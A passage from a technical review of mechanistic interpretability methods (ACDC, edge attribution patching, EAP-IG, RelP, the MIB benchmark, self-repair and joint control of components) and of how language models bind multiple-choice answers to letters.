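Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues applied the method to the standard account of induction heads, in a two-layer model with no MLP blocks. In that account, the key comes from a previous-token head, while the query and value come directly from the tokens. These paths explained only 28.2% of the induction heads' effect on the model's predictions. Adding paths through other first-layer heads raised the figure to 48.6%, so a short description of a circuit can be right about the main route and still miss about half of the effect.

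### Pruning connections one at a time

Tracing a circuit by hand takes many experiments. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 connections if you include MLP blocks and count each head's queries, keys and values separately. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), which they describe in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*.

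ACDC starts with the whole graph $G$ and keeps a pruned copy $H$. It moves from the output towards the input, and at each component it tries to remove every incoming connection in turn. To remove a connection $e$, it replaces the signal on that connection with the signal from the corrupted run. The removal becomes permanent if

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,H \setminus e) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,H) < \tau$$

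$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the pruned graph's predictions are from the full model's and is 0 when they are identical. A higher threshold $\tau$ gives a smaller circuit.

In one test task, the model should continue prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 connections for this task. Researchers had already found all 68 by hand, and the connections included all five types of component in the manual circuit.

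Other results were less stable, depending on the corrupted prompts, the metric and, in one case, the order in which the algorithm tried the connections. ACDC also missed the negative name movers unless the threshold was very low. With the logit difference as the metric, it did not find them at all, because removing a head that works against the right answer does not hurt performance. Conmy and colleagues' main benchmark was agreement with circuits found by hand, such as the John and Mary circuit, which has 1,041 connections. They warned that these circuits could themselves contain errors.

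The main obstacle in larger models is the amount of compute required. As *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) points out, ACDC needs a separate forward pass for every connection. A bigger model has many more connections, and each pass takes longer.

### Estimating every effect at once

Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed, replaces these separate runs with an estimate. A gradient describes how quickly a metric $L$, such as the logit difference, changes when a component's output $a$ changes slightly. One backward pass through the model computes the gradients for all components. Multiplying the gradient by the full change in the output estimates the effect of patching:

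$$L(a^{\text{corrupted}}) - L(a^{\text{clean}}) \approx \left(a^{\text{corrupted}} - a^{\text{clean}}\right)^{\top} \left.\frac{\partial L}{\partial a}\right|_{a^{\text{clean}}}$$

The method takes two forward passes and one backward pass per pair of prompts, however many components the model has. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied it to connections, ranked them by the size of the estimate and kept the highest-ranked ones. This version, called edge attribution patching (EAP), matched the hand-found circuits better than ACDC did on two of three tasks.

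The individual estimates were much less accurate than this result suggests. In a small model that completes Python documentation, they explained only 27% of the variation in the real patching effects. Syed and colleagues recommended using EAP to discard most connections and then running ACDC on the rest.

The estimate fails when the later layers respond to a component in a strongly nonlinear way. Suppose the component outputs a single number $a$, and the later layers turn it into a logit difference of $3 \times \min(a, 1)$. Let $a$ be 2 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. Patching in the corrupted value lowers the logit difference from 3 to 0, so the real effect is −3. But the function is flat above $a = 1$, so the gradient at $a = 2$ is 0 and the estimate is (0 − 2) × 0 = 0. Attribution patching would therefore discard this component, even though it determines the whole answer.

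Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, addressed this problem with EAP-IG, which adds a technique called integrated gradients. It blends the token vectors of the two prompts in $m$ steps and averages the gradient over them. For a connection from component $u$ to component $v$, the score is

$$\left(z_u^{\text{corrupted}} - z_u^{\text{clean}}\right)^{\top} \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\!\left(x^{\text{corrupted}} + \tfrac{k}{m}\left(x^{\text{clean}} - x^{\text{corrupted}}\right)\right)$$

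where $z_u$ is the output of $u$, $x$ stands for the token vectors and $\nabla_v L$ is the gradient with respect to the input of $v$.

In the example, suppose $a$ rises evenly from 0 to 2 as the prompts blend. With five steps, the gradient is 3 at $a$ = 0.4 and 0.8, and 0 at 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The average is 1.2 and the estimate is −2.4, much closer to −3. More steps would bring it closer. Hanna and colleagues found five steps sufficient, so the method takes about five times as much compute as EAP. On six tasks in GPT-2 small, the method's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's, though circuits built from real patching scores were sometimes better than both.

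Relevance patching, or RelP, keeps the cost of the simpler method but replaces the gradient. Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, define the score as

$$\left(a^{\text{corrupted}} - a^{\text{clean}}\right)^{\top} \rho$$

The coefficient $\rho$ comes from a backward pass that treats parts of the nonlinear steps as constants. For example, the normalisation step divides by the size of the vector, and the backward pass treats that size as fixed. It also treats an activation function in an MLP block as multiplication by the factor the function applied on this prompt.

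In the example, the saturated function turned 2 into 1, so the rule treats it as multiplication by 0.5. That gives $\rho$ = 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 and an estimate of −3, which is correct. But if the corrupted value were 1 instead of 0, the logit difference would stay at 3, so the real effect would be 0. RelP would estimate −1.5, while the ordinary gradient would correctly give 0.

Jafari and colleagues compared both estimates with real patching on 100 pairs of John and Mary prompts. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the real effects was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. For attention outputs they were often close, and attribution patching was slightly better in GPT-2 small. The largest model, Qwen2-7B, was the hardest for both, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.62 for RelP and 0.23 to 0.47 for attribution patching. RelP's near-perfect results in small models are therefore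 weak evidence that it will be accurate in large ones.

Researchers can also run the method in the restoring direction. To do this, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) computes the coefficients on the corrupted prompt and scores the effect of patching in clean outputs.

### Comparing the methods

Agreement with a circuit found by hand is a weak standard if that circuit is incomplete. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) instead mostly measures how well circuits reproduce the model's behaviour. Its circuit track covers the John and Mary task, arithmetic, simple four-option questions about colours, and easy and hard sets of school science questions. It uses GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, but does not test every model on every task.

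Each method ranks the model's connections, and the benchmark builds circuits of ten sizes from the ranking, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them. Everything outside a circuit $C$ takes its value from a run on a changed prompt. With $m$ for the logit difference, faithfulness is

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(\text{model}) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $\varnothing$ is the model with every connection ablated. One overall score is the average faithfulness across circuit sizes, which rewards methods for finding components that help performance. The other is the average distance between faithfulness and 1. It also penalises circuits that outperform the model, as a circuit can if it leaves out negative heads. The table gives this distance for four of the eleven combinations of task and model (lower is better).

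| Method | Cost per pair of prompts | John and Mary, GPT-2 small | John and Mary, Qwen-2.5 | Colour questions, Qwen-2.5 | Hard science questions, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | None | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Real patching of each connection | One forward pass per connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.56 | Too costly |
| EAP | Two forward passes, one backward | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
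| EAP-IG, blending inputs | About five times EAP | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG, blending component outputs | As above, times the number of layers | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.37 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | Two forward passes, one backward | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.69 |

Mueller and colleagues concluded that EAP-IG with blended inputs performed best on average, but its lead is small. Its average distance across all eleven combinations was 0.07, compared with 0.08 for EAP and 0.09 for the version that blends component outputs. Ranking connections worked much better than ranking whole components, because including a component also brings in all its outgoing connections.

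The poor results for real patching are more surprising, since the faster methods only approximate it. Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples because it takes more compute. It also measures the effect of each connection separately, which may not predict the effect of ablating thousands together. Real patching also did poorly on a model that they had trained to contain a known circuit. On a scale where 1 means a perfect ranking of the true connections and 0.5 is chance, it scored 0.28, while EAP scored 0.73 and EAP-IG between 0.71 and 0.81.

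The benchmark has a public leaderboard that accepts new methods, and Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) used it for an open competition, reported in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) later tested RelP in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. On Llama-3.1, RelP's average distance was 0.08, the same as EAP's and slightly better than the 0.10 for EAP-IG with blended inputs. RelP was best on the hard science questions, at 0.15, but worse than both other methods on the easy ones. On this evidence, no single method is clearly best, and the method that needs the least compute is a strong baseline.

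### Neurons and learned features

Automatic search returns a graph but does not show what its parts do. An attention head or MLP block may do several jobs, and finding a whole MLP block in a circuit reveals little about what the block contributes. Some researchers therefore trace circuits through smaller units.

One option is to learn the units with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a layer's activity as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at a time. In Pythia-70M, a small research model, Jafari and colleagues found that about 100 such features accounted for most of the model's ability to match verbs to subjects, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half of it. Such results encouraged the view that individual neurons are a poor unit for circuits.

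Arora and colleagues, from Stanford University and the research group Transluce, challenged that view. They argued that earlier comparisons used the numbers an MLP block writes to the residual stream, when the natural units are the values inside the block, just after its nonlinear function. On verb agreement in Llama-3.1 8B, switching to these inner neurons made circuits about 100 times smaller. With RelP as the scoring method, about 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 inner neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness, and the neuron circuits were about as small as those made from learned features.

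They also traced how the model answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Anthropic researchers had studied this task in 2025 with attribution graphs, which show how learned features influence one another and the output on a single prompt. Their features came from a cross-layer transcoder, a network trained to imitate the MLP blocks with sparse features. One group of features represented Texas as an intermediate step between Dallas and Austin.

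Arora and colleagues found a similar structure in Llama without training any extra network. Their method selected 257 neurons. They picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted these into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the Texas neurons made the model name the capitals of other states. Changing the strength of a single "say a capital" neuron switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state on most of 50 such questions. Heads and MLP blocks are too coarse to reveal an intermediate step like "Texas".

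Both kinds of small unit have drawbacks. Learned features require training a separate network for each model, and they reproduce the model's activity imperfectly. The remainder goes into error terms that have no interpretation, and removing those for the residual stream in Pythia-70M severely damaged performance. Neurons avoid this error, but their graphs are large. Starting from 1,000 neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to exceed 80% faithfulness. They relied on automatically generated descriptions to interpret the neurons, chose the 23 in their diagram by hand, and acknowledged that a reasonably complete circuit is still too large for a person to interpret easily.

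Their neuron graphs also treat attention weights as fixed, so they can show what a head copies but not why it attends to one word instead of another. In the John and Mary circuit, the S-inhibition heads make the model choose "Mary" over "John" by changing the name movers' queries. A graph with fixed attention weights would leave out that connection.

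## Joint control by several components

Activation patching usually scores one component at a time. These scores can mislead when a model's answer is under joint control, meaning that a set of components determines the answer but no single member does. Each component in the set can look unimportant, or each can appear to determine the answer by itself.

### Two toy cases

Suppose heads A and B both carry information about the right answer, and head C makes a small contribution of its own. Their signals $a$, $b$ and $c$ are 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. If either A or B is enough, the logit difference could be

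$$\text{LD} = 3.6\,\max(a, b) + 0.4\,c - 2$$

The logit difference is 2 in the clean run and −2 in the corrupted run. Corrupting component A alone leaves it at 2, because component B still carries the signal. Corrupting both lowers it to −1.6. In the corrupted run, restoring A alone raises it from −2 to 1.6, and restoring B as well does not raise it further.

If the model needs both heads, a minimum replaces the maximum and the results reverse. The table gives each effect as a share of the gap of 4 between the two runs.

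| Arrangement | Test | A alone | B alone | A and B together | C alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either A or B is enough | Corrupting | 0% | 0% | 90% | 10% |
| Either A or B is enough | Restoring | 90% | 90% | 90% | 10% |
| The model needs both | Corrupting | 90% | 90% | 90% | 10% |
| The model needs both | Restoring | 0% | 0% | 90% | 10% |

If heads A and B together carry 90% of an effect and head C carries the other 10%, testing one head at a time can give the wrong ranking. When either A or B is enough to produce their share, ranking heads by corruption puts C first and discards A and B. When the model needs both, ranking by restoration gives the same wrong result. Restoration does identify A and B in the first case, and corruption does in the second, but each test credits A and B with 90% apiece, so the scores for the three heads add up to 190%.

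The interaction between two components measures how far their separate effects are from adding up. If $\Delta$ is the fall in the logit difference after corruption, the interaction is

$$\Delta_{AB} - \Delta_A - \Delta_B$$

The interaction between two components is the effect of ablating both together minus the effects of ablating each alone. If ablating two heads together has an effect of 3.6, the interaction is 3.6 − 0 − 0 = 3.6 when either head is enough, and 3.6 − 3.6 − 3.6 = −3.6 when the model needs both. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) reports non-negligible interactions between a head and an MLP block in each of three circuits in a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

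However, components can jointly control an answer without interacting. If restoring each of ten heads adds 0.4 to a logit difference that starts at −2, the effects are purely additive, but the model's preference changes only once a researcher has restored six heads.

### Backups, self-repair and opposition

Backup heads, such as GPT-2 small's backup name movers, are a real example of a case where either of two components can be enough. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) measured how much ablating one head at a time underestimates their importance. When the paper ranked heads by their separate effects in the intact model, a known backup ranked above another head only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Ranking heads by how much their effect grew after the three name movers were removed raised this to 94%.

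Compensation also occurs in larger models. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family on 1,209 factual prompts. They ablated an attention layer by replacing its output with its output from other prompts, then measured how the direct effects of all later layers changed. In one example, ablating attention in layer 18 made attention in layer 20 contribute more to the answer. They call this compensation the Hydra effect.

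Late MLP blocks provided another part of the compensation. They often lowered the logit of the model's top answer, but lowered it less once the attention layer promoting that answer was removed. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Wang and colleagues had suggested that GPT-2 learned to compensate because of dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. The Chinchilla model was trained without dropout and still compensated, so dropout cannot be the general explanation.

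Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the measurements to single heads and ordinary text. They define self-repair as the change in the right answer's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found self-repair in the later layers of several model families. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the right answer's logit rose after the ablation.

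Some self-repair needs no response from any other component. Removing a head's output usually makes the final vector slightly smaller, and normalisation then divides by a smaller number, which enlarges everything that remains. If the vector's size changes from $\rho$ to $\rho'$ and nothing else responds, the change in the logit is

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{\rho}{\rho'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{\rho}{\rho'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

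where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Take a logit of 10, a head that contributes 0.5, and a ratio $\rho/\rho'$ of 1.02. The logit changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31 instead of −0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimated that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average in many layers, though they treat the figure as a rough indication.

Opposing components can also make a model appear to repair itself after an ablation. Suppose a head adds 1 to the right answer's logit, and a later neuron responds to the head by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.3, even though no backup component took over. Rushing and Nanda found neurons that behave this way, usually a few on any one prompt, with different neurons involved on different prompts. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that such opposition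 is already present in the intact model. On the John and Mary task, all seven heads that fit its account opposed the heads that promote the answer.

A small ablation effect can mean that the model has a true backup, which gives it a second way to reach the answer. A counterweight can also produce a small effect, because promotion and opposition nearly cancelled out before the ablation. In that case the model may have only one way to reach the answer. Even the backup name movers may not serve only as backups. Rushing and Nanda observed them copying names in ordinary text and speculated that many heads can do a job if an earlier head has not already done it.

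The separate effects of several components do not necessarily add up to their joint effect. The size of the difference can depend on the behaviour as well as the heads. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) ablated ten heads together while studying sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. The joint effect was 0.96 times the sum of the separate effects for one of three kinds of sycophancy, and 1.27 to 1.48 times for the other two.

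### Testing a set

The simplest test of a set of components is cumulative patching. A researcher ranks components by their separate effects, then patches the top one, the top two, the top four and so on. The results show how many components it takes to recover the answer, but any component whose importance is missed by the separate scores will also be ranked too low.

Greedy selection rescores the remaining components after each choice and adds the one that helps most. This avoids counting a redundant component twice, but it can still miss members of the set. In the toy case where either A or B is enough, greedy restoration picks A and then C, which together recover the whole gap, and leaves out B. If both A and B are required, greedy restoration picks C and then stops, because neither A nor B helps alone. Testing every combination would avoid these misses but quickly becomes impractical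 as the sets get larger. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads, and Pythia-1B, which has only 128 heads, has about 10.7 million sets of four.

Ablating any dozen heads may damage a model enough to change its answer, so researchers compare the chosen set with random sets of the same size, ideally from the same layers. They should also choose the set on some prompts and test it on others, because the highest of several hundred noisy scores will be partly luck, and testing on the same prompts would include that luck in the measured effect.

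*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) shows how easily an apparent effect can weaken under such checks. Its chosen heads seemed to matter more for the target task than for arithmetic, but random heads would show as large an advantage about 8% of the time. In a rerun with 500 examples, fixed in advance, that figure rose to 27%. The paper also warns against metrics that are already near their floor or ceiling, and against a programming error that fails to remove any one head because it zeroes part of the attention output after the output matrix has mixed the heads together.

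### Label fixation in Pythia-1B

Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, used several of these tests on a failure of in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. Each prompt contained eight labelled descriptions, such as "barks, fetches sticks: dog", and a new description to label. When all eight examples had the label "cat", Pythia-1B labelled none of the dog descriptions correctly. With balanced labels, it got 56% right.

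Liu paired each failing prompt with a balanced one that ended in the same description, then copied attention outputs at the answer position from the balanced run into the failing run. Patching layers 7, 10 and 11 together raised the average probability of "dog" from 0.048 to 0.431, close to the 0.443 for the balanced prompts. Patching each layer alone recovered 48%, 26% and 42% of the gap, respectively.

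The model has only 16 layers, so Liu could test all 560 sets of three layers. The chosen set ranked second, while the average set recovered 18%. The result also held on orderings of the examples that Liu had not used to select the set, with recovery between 95% and 104% in the three fully separate folds. Those tests reused the same eight examples, so they show that the result is robust to reordering but not whether it holds for new content.

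Liu then patched single heads, ranked them by recovery and patched the best ones together:

| Heads patched together | Layers of the added heads | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 16.7% |
| 2 | 8 | 39.1% |
| 4 | 7, 10 | 87.6% |
| 8 | 8, 12, 13, 14 | 129.8% |

Four heads in three layers together recover most of the gap, although the best single head recovers only a sixth of it. Patching eight heads makes the model favour "dog" more strongly than it does on the balanced prompts, so the larger set isn't a better account of the normal behaviour.

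Liu describes the heads' effects as super-additive, but the experiment is weak evidence that the heads amplify one another. None of the four recovered more than 16.7% alone, so their separate scores add up to at most 67%, well below their joint recovery of 87.6%. However, Liu measured recovery in probability, which can make additive effects on a logit look super-additive. Converting the average probabilities to log-odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, gives recoveries of roughly 34%, 59%, 93% and 117% for the four rows. On that scale, the heads' separate effects could easily account for their joint effect. The experiment is still good evidence that control is spread over several heads.

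Liu also set the heads' outputs to zero in the failing run. The probability of "dog" stayed near zero, and accuracy on the balanced prompts fell. Liu concluded that the heads are sufficient to restore the normal answer but not necessary for the fixation, and suggested that redundant pathways compensate for their removal.

The evidence that the four heads in the patching result are unnecessary is less direct. Liu used direct logit attribution to choose which heads to ablate, and one of the top two by that measure is not among those four. Zeroing a head that promotes labels in general also removes any support it would give to "dog", so the right answer could fail to return even if no other component acts as a backup.

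### Chain-of-thought answers in Qwen2.5-0.5B

Joint control is harder to trace when a model writes out its reasoning before answering, because relevant information may appear at many tokens. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026) studied Qwen2.5-0.5B, a 24-layer model, on 32 arithmetic word problems. The clean prompt contained an example with written reasoning, and the corrupted prompt contained one with only an answer.

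"Sequential" refers to the tokens, not to greedy selection of heads. For each token of the written reasoning, Dura and colleagues copied one head's output into the corrupted run, just after "The answer is". They grouped the tokens by part of speech and took the three best heads for each group. They then patched the combined set, about 12 heads per problem.

Patching single heads did not meaningfully shift the output, but patching the sets did. On average, patching a set reduced the distance between the model's predictions and the clean run's from 0.39 to 0.24, on a scale from 0 to 0.69. Heads and outputs taken from the reasoning for another problem recovered about 10% of the gap in the model's preference for the right answer. Random activations recovered none of it on average, even though Dura and colleagues selected the best heads for those too. This comparison matters because they chose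 and tested each set on the same problem.

Between 95% and 98% of the chosen heads were in layers 8 to 23, the middle and late thirds of the network. An even spread across layers would put 67% there, and the share with random activations was 75% to 78%. Layer 14 was the most common layer in every condition, with 25% to 30% of the choices for real activations and 14% for random ones. Some of this pattern across layers therefore reflects where the model is sensitive to any disturbance, rather than where it carries information from the reasoning.

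Ablation gave similar results. Zeroing the chosen heads throughout the written reasoning cut accuracy from 65.6% to 0%, while zeroing the same number of random heads cut it to 37.5%. But zeroing heads chosen for their response to random activations cut it to 12.5%, or four correct answers out of 32. Ablating the chosen heads also lowered accuracy on bare equations such as "28 − 15 =" from 34.4% to 9.4%, while ablating random heads made no difference. The chosen heads are important to the model, but not a circuit specific to written reasoning.

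### Late components that suppress a right answer

Components can also jointly produce a wrong answer. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) gave Llama, Qwen and Gemma models prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The right answer was always 1, 2 or 3, and most models did little better than the 33% expected from guessing.

A simple linear classifier could read the right count from the models' residual streams at the word's last token, with more than 80% accuracy in most layers, even for words not in its training data. In Qwen2.5-3B, its accuracy was lower at the answer position, so some information seems to be lost between the two positions. Activation patching did not identify any single head that reliably carried the count to the answer position.

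Datta and colleagues then used the logit lens on about 100 wrong answers to see where the wrong count pulled ahead of the right one. In Qwen2.5-3B, the second-to-last MLP block widened the probability gap by about 4 percentage points, the last layer's attention heads by 9 and the last MLP block by 8. In Llama-3.2-3B, nearly all of the late change came from the last MLP block, which widened the gap by about 7.5 points. Larger and instruction-tuned versions showed similar patterns. One late head in Qwen also had a negative patching score, which supports the view that some late components work against the right count.

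"Suppression" may still be too strong a word here. The gap between the two probabilities also widens if a component raises the probability of the wrong answer without lowering that of the right one. Because the analysis covers only prompts that the model got wrong, the wrong answer had to become more probable than the right one at some point in the model. The classifier's success also does not prove that the model had worked out the count in a form that later layers could use. Ablating the late components together and checking whether the right count becomes the top answer would be a more direct test.

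Liu reports a similar reversal in Llama-3.2-1B. With every example labelled "cat", the logit lens favoured "dog" for almost all dog descriptions in layers 9 to 11, but for none by layer 14. Liu interprets this as late layers overriding a right answer. However, every description in this test was of a dog, so a general preference for "dog" in the middle layers would give the same result. The lens also favoured "dog" almost every time on the balanced prompts, where the model's final accuracy was only 49%. Patching provides stronger evidence that later layers contribute to the failure, because replacing attention outputs in five layers, including layers 14 and 15, recovered 89% of the gap.

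## How models choose among multiple-choice options

To answer "B" to the planet question, a model has to judge how well each option fits the question, choose Mercury, and find the letter that belongs to it. Researchers call this last step symbol binding. A model could give the wrong letter because it lacks the relevant knowledge about planets or because it fails to connect "Mercury" with "B".

A language model can get a multiple-choice question wrong because it doesn't know the answer or because it can't match the answer to its letter. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested three sizes of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla on MMLU, a benchmark of four-option exam questions in many subjects. The 7-billion-parameter version chose the right letter 26% of the time, about as often as guessing would. When they scored the text of the options instead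 of the letters, it was right 32% of the time. It also did no better than chance on questions that only asked which option repeated a given word. This version seems to have known some answers without being able to turn them into letters. The 70-billion-parameter version scored 68% by letter and 65% by text.

An attention head can read only from its own position and earlier ones, which limits where each step can happen. Suppose each option of the planet question is on its own line:

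| Position | What the model has read | What the residual stream there could contain |
|---|---|---|
| "B" | The question and "Venus" | That this is the second label, and whether Venus fits |
| Line break after "Mercury" | The above and "Mercury" | Whether Mercury fits, and its letter and place in the list |
| Line break after "Earth" | All four options | Which option wins |
| Final colon | The whole prompt | The winner and its letter |

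The model could get the letter to the final colon, the answer position, in at least two ways. It could work out that the second option is right and then copy the second label. Alternatively, an early head could copy "B" to the end of Mercury's line, and a later head could fetch it from there. Both routes give the same answer on an ordinary prompt, so researchers need altered prompts to tell them apart.

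### Content gatherers and correct letter heads

Lieberum and colleagues studied the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, which has 80 layers with 64 attention heads each, to test whether methods developed on models like GPT-2 small would work at that size. They used questions from six MMLU topics on which Chinchilla did particularly well.

They began with direct logit attribution. For each component, they took its contribution $\Delta$ to the right letter $y$ and subtracted its average contribution to the four letters:

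$$\Delta_{\text{net}}(y) = \Delta(y) - \frac{1}{4}\sum_{j \in \{A,B,C,D\}} \Delta(j)$$

Like the logit difference, this measure leaves out components that only make the model answer with a letter, regardless of which one. Across 128 prompts, 45 components (32 of the model's 5,120 heads and 13 of its 80 MLP blocks) accounted for 80% of the total positive effect. When the researchers copied the outputs of all 45 from one prompt into a run on another prompt with a different right answer, the model gave the first prompt's correct letter with most of its usual accuracy.

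The 32 heads fall into four rough groups, according to where they attend from the answer position:

- Correct letter heads attend to the right letter and copy it.
- Single letter heads mostly attend to one fixed letter, whatever the answer is.
- Uniform heads spread their attention over all four letters.
- Amplification heads attend to the last few tokens and probably strengthen information that is already there.

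Most of the 13 MLP blocks also specialised. They strongly promoted one or two letters when those were correct, but helped little or even did harm when the answer was another letter. So part of the model's success came from components that do not carry out a general method on their own.

The head with the largest direct effect was L40 H62 (layer 40, head 62), a correct letter head. The residual stream at "B" cannot contain a judgement about Mercury, so the information that "B" is the letter to copy must usually reach the head through its query at the answer position.

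Lieberum and colleagues used path patching to find which heads shape that query. L24 H18 had the most consistent influence. It attends from the answer position to the last tokens of the correct option's text, and they called heads of this type content gatherers. Its direct effect on the logits was small but its total effect was large, because it acts mainly through the correct letter heads. On the planet question, L24 H18 would attend to the end of "Mercury", and L40 H62 would use its output to find "B".

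At the label positions, mostly after layer 15, MLP blocks strengthen the signal that a correct letter head copies to the output as a letter. They do this for all four letters, whether right or wrong.

A head could also find the right letter by elimination, without a content gatherer. It would exclude any label that comes after the right option, and among the rest favour the label with the most wrong options before it. For example, if option A is Venus and option B is Mercury, the right answer, the head would exclude "C" and "D" because they come after Mercury, and favour "B" over "A" because a wrong option, Venus, comes before "B". Lieberum and colleagues thought that one head, L30 H45, might do something similar.

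Some results did not fit the account. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects. On prompts where B was right, nearly all 45 components had a negative total effect when patched alone. Lieberum and colleagues suspected that other components compensate for a single patch, but they had no firm explanation. Their account of the content gatherers is also preliminary, because they did not work out how these heads recognise the right option.

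### A place in the list, or a particular letter?

Lieberum and colleagues then asked what a correct letter head matches when it compares its query with the four labels. They split each query $q$ and key $k$ into an average over prompts and a deviation from it:

$$q \cdot k = \bar{q}\cdot\bar{k} + \delta_q\cdot\bar{k} + \bar{q}\cdot\delta_k + \delta_q\cdot\delta_k$$

The first two terms are the same for every label, so they cannot favour one over another. The third could help only if the key at each label encoded whether that label was correct. In practice, only the last term distinguished the correct label from the others.

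These deviations could be compressed into three dimensions. The keys formed four tight clusters, arranged like the corners of a tetrahedron, and the queries pointed towards the cluster for the right answer, though less cleanly. Three dimensions are expected, because four cluster centres always fit into three once their average is removed. The more informative result is that patching attention patterns computed from only these dimensions worked as well as patching the full ones.

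The clusters might represent places in a list (first, second, third, fourth) or the letters themselves. To find out which, the researchers changed the prompts. Replacing line breaks with full stops or semicolons made no significant difference, and neither did removing the introductory sentence. The heads did not depend on a fixed token position either, since the patches worked between prompts of different lengths.

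When the labels were changed to random capitals such as O, E, B and P, patching the compressed attention recovered only a third to a half of the performance, measured by the model's loss. The queries and keys still pointed in roughly the same directions as with the original labels, but they were shorter, which weakens the match. If both were half as long, their dot product would be a quarter as large.

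When the options were labelled 1 to 4, Chinchilla did poorly, and the correct letter heads seemed to contribute nothing. In an informal check, these heads paid almost no attention to the numbers. They therefore seem to combine a fairly general signal for an item's place in a list with something specific to the letters A, B, C and D. The description "heads that copy the label of the nth item" fits them well on ordinary exam questions but would give wrong predictions on other questions.

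### Layer 24 in OLMo

The Chinchilla study covered one benchmark and one model, whose weights are not public. In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) studied three open models: OLMo 7B Instruct, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 1.5B. They used MMLU, the commonsense benchmark HellaSwag, and colour questions of their own. A typical colour question is "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?", followed by four colours. All three models named the right colour every time when there were no options, so mistakes on the multiple-choice version suggest a problem with symbol binding.

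One experiment copied the residual stream at the answer position between versions of a question that had the right option in different places, one layer at a time. In OLMo, which has 32 layers, copying the state from before layer 24 did not change which letter the model chose, except for a small effect at layers 22 and 23 on HellaSwag. Copying the state after layer 24 did change the letter, and later layers did not undo the change. Patching attention and MLP outputs separately showed that attention was mainly responsible, and that a single head in layer 24 produced most of attention's effect.

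The logit lens, however, showed the largest increases in the right letter's score at layers 26 and 29. Attention in layers 26, 27 and 29 widened the gap between the right letter's score and the others, while the MLP blocks raised the scores of all four letters. In each layer, only one to four of the 32 attention heads had a noticeable effect on any letter's logit. Layer 24 therefore seems to bring in information that determines the answer, and later layers turn that information into a high score for a letter.

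Unusual labels made the later steps easier to see. When the options were labelled Q, Z, R and X, OLMo's middle layers first gave some probability to A, B, C and D, although those labels were not in the prompt. At layer 29, the model switched abruptly to the letters in the prompt. Patching also showed that the model clearly promoted these letters only from layer 29 onwards.

In another test, Wiegreffe and colleagues kept the correct option in the same position and changed only the labels, from letters to the numbers 1 to 4. Layer 29 was again the important layer. As one possible explanation, they suggested that layer 24 might encode the option's position and layer 29 the symbol found there. This fits both experiments, but they did not isolate a signal for position.

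In all three families, a few layers in the middle or later part of the network determined the answer, mainly through attention, and for a given model these layers were much the same on easy and hard questions. The exact layers and the sizes of the logits differed, even between OLMo and Llama, which are about the same size. Qwen also switched from A–D to unusual letters, at layer 23 of 28, but Wiegreffe and colleagues did not report such a switch in Llama. Qwen showed an early preference for "A" around layer 20, perhaps because "A" is such a common token. One head dominated in OLMo, but this does not show that the other two models depend on a single head.

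### Does the model decide before the answer position?

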